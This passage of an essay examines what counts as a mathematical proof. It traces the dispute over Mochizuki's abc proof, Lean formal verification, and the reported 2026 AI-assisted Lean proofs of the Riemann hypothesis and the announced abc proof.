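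One of the three was Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2018. That March, he and Jakob Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's branch of mathematics, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They left convinced that it had a gap nobody could fix.

Mochizuki's argument compares the volumes of two sets, each belonging to its own copy of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix describe this comparison as requiring conversions from copy to copy around a circle of six. Each conversion is fine by itself, but the two directions around the circle give different scales, as if a sum of money changed in value depending on the order in which it passed through six currency exchanges. As a result, they say, the inequality compares the wrong quantities, and if one forces the scales to agree, it gives no information.

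Mochizuki answered that they had treated as identical objects that his theory keeps distinct. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) adds that they never proved that their simplified version is logically related to the original, and that they refused his offers of further discussion. The complaint about the simplified version has some force, since refuting it refutes the original only if the simplification left out nothing important. But the person who claims a theorem has to supply the proof. Scholze had asked for a specific diagram that should exist if the objection was mistaken, and according to Woit, nobody had produced it by 2021.

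*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* published the four papers in March 2021. The journal is based at Mochizuki's own institute, and he was its editor-in-chief, though editors normally stand aside when they submit work. Woit asked why the editors didn't anonymously publish a referee's answer to Scholze and Stix, if they had one. That seems the right thing to ask for. Mochizuki points out that his papers have passed peer review while the objection hasn't, but Heawood's map would have refuted Kempe's proof even without peer review.

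Counting supporters does not help much either. In 2017 Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago complained that abc was "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else". The next year Ivan Fesenko, an ally of Mochizuki's, said that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. But readers who got stuck at Corollary 3.12 mostly gave up, so the group that had studied the proof in depth excluded many of the doubters.

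Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona thinks both sides are wrong. According to *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025), the proof needs many distinct versions of a certain structure, which amount to different versions of arithmetic. Joshi argues that Mochizuki asserted these versions exist without proving it, and that Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that such versions can't exist. He says his own papers construct them and that abc is therefore established.

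Mochizuki has rejected this offer of help. In his 2025 report, he likens a series of preprints on the same structures to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot and says their author isn't a professional in the relevant fields. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but Joshi, who believes in the theory and wants to save it, agrees with its best-known critics that the published proof is incomplete. Their agreement makes it more likely that the proof has a gap, though not necessarily a fatal one. In *The abc of Number Theory*, a January lecture, Waldschmidt (2026) still called abc a conjecture.

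### Whether a proof has to convince anyone

Three months after Mochizuki posted his papers, the mathematician and writer Cathy O'Neil argued that he had not proved the abc conjecture "even if the stuff in his manuscript is correct". In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), she calls proof a social construct. She says an argument becomes a proof when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that the author must do the convincing rather than leave them to decipher it.

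O'Neil compares Mochizuki with two mathematicians who did explain their proofs to other experts. Andrew Wiles lectured on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, found a gap, filled it with Richard Taylor's help and explained the new version. Grigori Perelman had written only an outline of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, but he built on a known method and answered experts' questions. If Mochizuki disappeared into the woods and a patient reader, M, made his manuscripts clear enough for number theorists to follow, O'Neil would call the result the "Mochizuki and M Theorem" and split the credit equally.

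Her account of an author's duties is persuasive. A community with limited time can't be expected to spend years on every 500-page manuscript, and it can't accept an argument that hardly anybody understands. But her definition gives odd results for the older cases. Kempe's 1879 argument convinced his colleagues, so it would have been a proof until Heawood found the flaw in 1890, even though the flaw had been there from the start. Heegner's 1952 argument would have become a proof only when mathematicians accepted it, several years after his death, though the text hadn't changed.

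It is simpler to call an argument valid if its conclusion follows, and persuasive if people can tell that it does. O'Neil could accept this and reserve the word "proof" for arguments that are both, which would be a decision about a word, like the vote on Pluto. Her practical point would still hold, because mathematicians can build only on arguments whose validity they have some way of recognising.

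Mochizuki takes the opposite view from hers. He warns against letting the validity of a mathematical claim become "a matter of social/political dynamics" instead of rigorous proof. Yet the assurances he offers to people who can't follow the proof (peer review, workshops and the number of professionals who understand the theory) all depend on other people's acceptance, though he has also been looking for one that doesn't.

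### What a computer can check

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. Its kernel, a small component that everything else relies on, rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow. In a 2025 report, Mochizuki calls a Lean version of his theory an important goal and describes progress towards it. Lean is attractive here because anyone who treated two objects as the same, or as different, would have to define exactly what they are.

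A successful attempt to formalize the proof in Lean would be more informative than a failed one. If Lean verified Corollary 3.12 from standard definitions alone, Scholze and Stix would have to be wrong about that version of the argument. If nobody managed to write the proof in Lean, Mochizuki's supporters could say that the programmers hadn't understood it, much as Joseph Weber could say that his critics' detectors weren't good enough.

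People still have work to do after a proof passes a check in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes that work in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He starts with whether the statement in Lean is the theorem its authors say it is. His example is a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

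Lean still accepts this as a well-formed statement, because stating something isn't proving it. It would reject any attempted proof, so this slip is harmless. A slip that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. Suppose the author had also accidentally required that a be larger than c. Then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, and Lean would correctly certify a one-line proof of something no one had ever doubted.

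In a collection of 722 papers that OpenAI had released the month before, Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so. Sometimes the statement itself is very hard to read. The definitions behind a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic kinds of symmetry, take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

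The next step is to get the code to run, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a larger one. Once the code runs, checkers have to confirm that it proves the intended statement and that the proof is valid.

### One day for the Riemann hypothesis

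On 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof was a much larger test of Buzzard's questions. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

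The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, going through Buzzard's questions in turn:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
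- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers mattered because any one of them could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how people had found a run of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers earlier that year, as AI models became good at finding them. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another that somebody else wrote from scratch. All of them could still share a flaw in Lean's underlying logic, so two of the checkers came with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. That proof relies on ordinary set theory.

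Mathematicians have disagreed about a 500-page proof for fourteen years, yet they accepted one of 17 million lines in about a day. They didn't understand the longer proof any better. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it exceeded 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report, noted after the certification that nobody had yet understood the proof.

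O'Neil wanted somebody to understand an argument before it counted as a proof, and nobody understands this one. It still gives everyone excellent reason to accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But it doesn't yet explain why the hypothesis is true, which is much of what mathematicians want from a proof and can't get from a certificate.

### Forty-one files without proofs

On 7 December 2026, Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, again working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous conjectures. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) counts 41 Lean files. As of 8 December, the files contained only the statements of the conjectures, without proofs. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) explains that the word "sorry" appears in place of each proof, which is how Lean users mark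 a gap they plan to fill later. Alpöge said the proofs would be out soon, and the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt expected the same.

Files like these let other people check in advance that the statements are right. They also let mathematicians claim priority. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) had reported in September that mathematicians were starting to use Lean as a time-stamp, and one commentator compared Alpöge's release to Robert Hooke's publication of his law of springs as an anagram in 1676. But anybody can state the abc conjecture in Lean and write "sorry" in place of a proof. Until the proofs appear, the reason to believe the announcement is Alpöge's record, which is good after November.

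| | Is the claim true? | Is the proof valid? | Do experts accept the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe on four colours, in 1885 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heegner on Gauss's problem, in 1960 | Yes | Essentially | No |
| Mochizuki on abc, in December 2026 | Alpöge has announced a proof | Disputed | Few outside his circle |
| Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis, in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though nobody yet understands it |

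If Alpöge's proof of abc passes the same checks as his last one, it will establish that abc is true, but not whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012. Similarly, Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem didn't make Kempe's earlier proof valid. Mochizuki's supporters might feel vindicated, but a false step can lead to a true conclusion, and the argument for Corollary 3.12 would be no better or worse than before. Somebody would still have to write that argument out in Lean, or produce the diagram that Scholze asked for.
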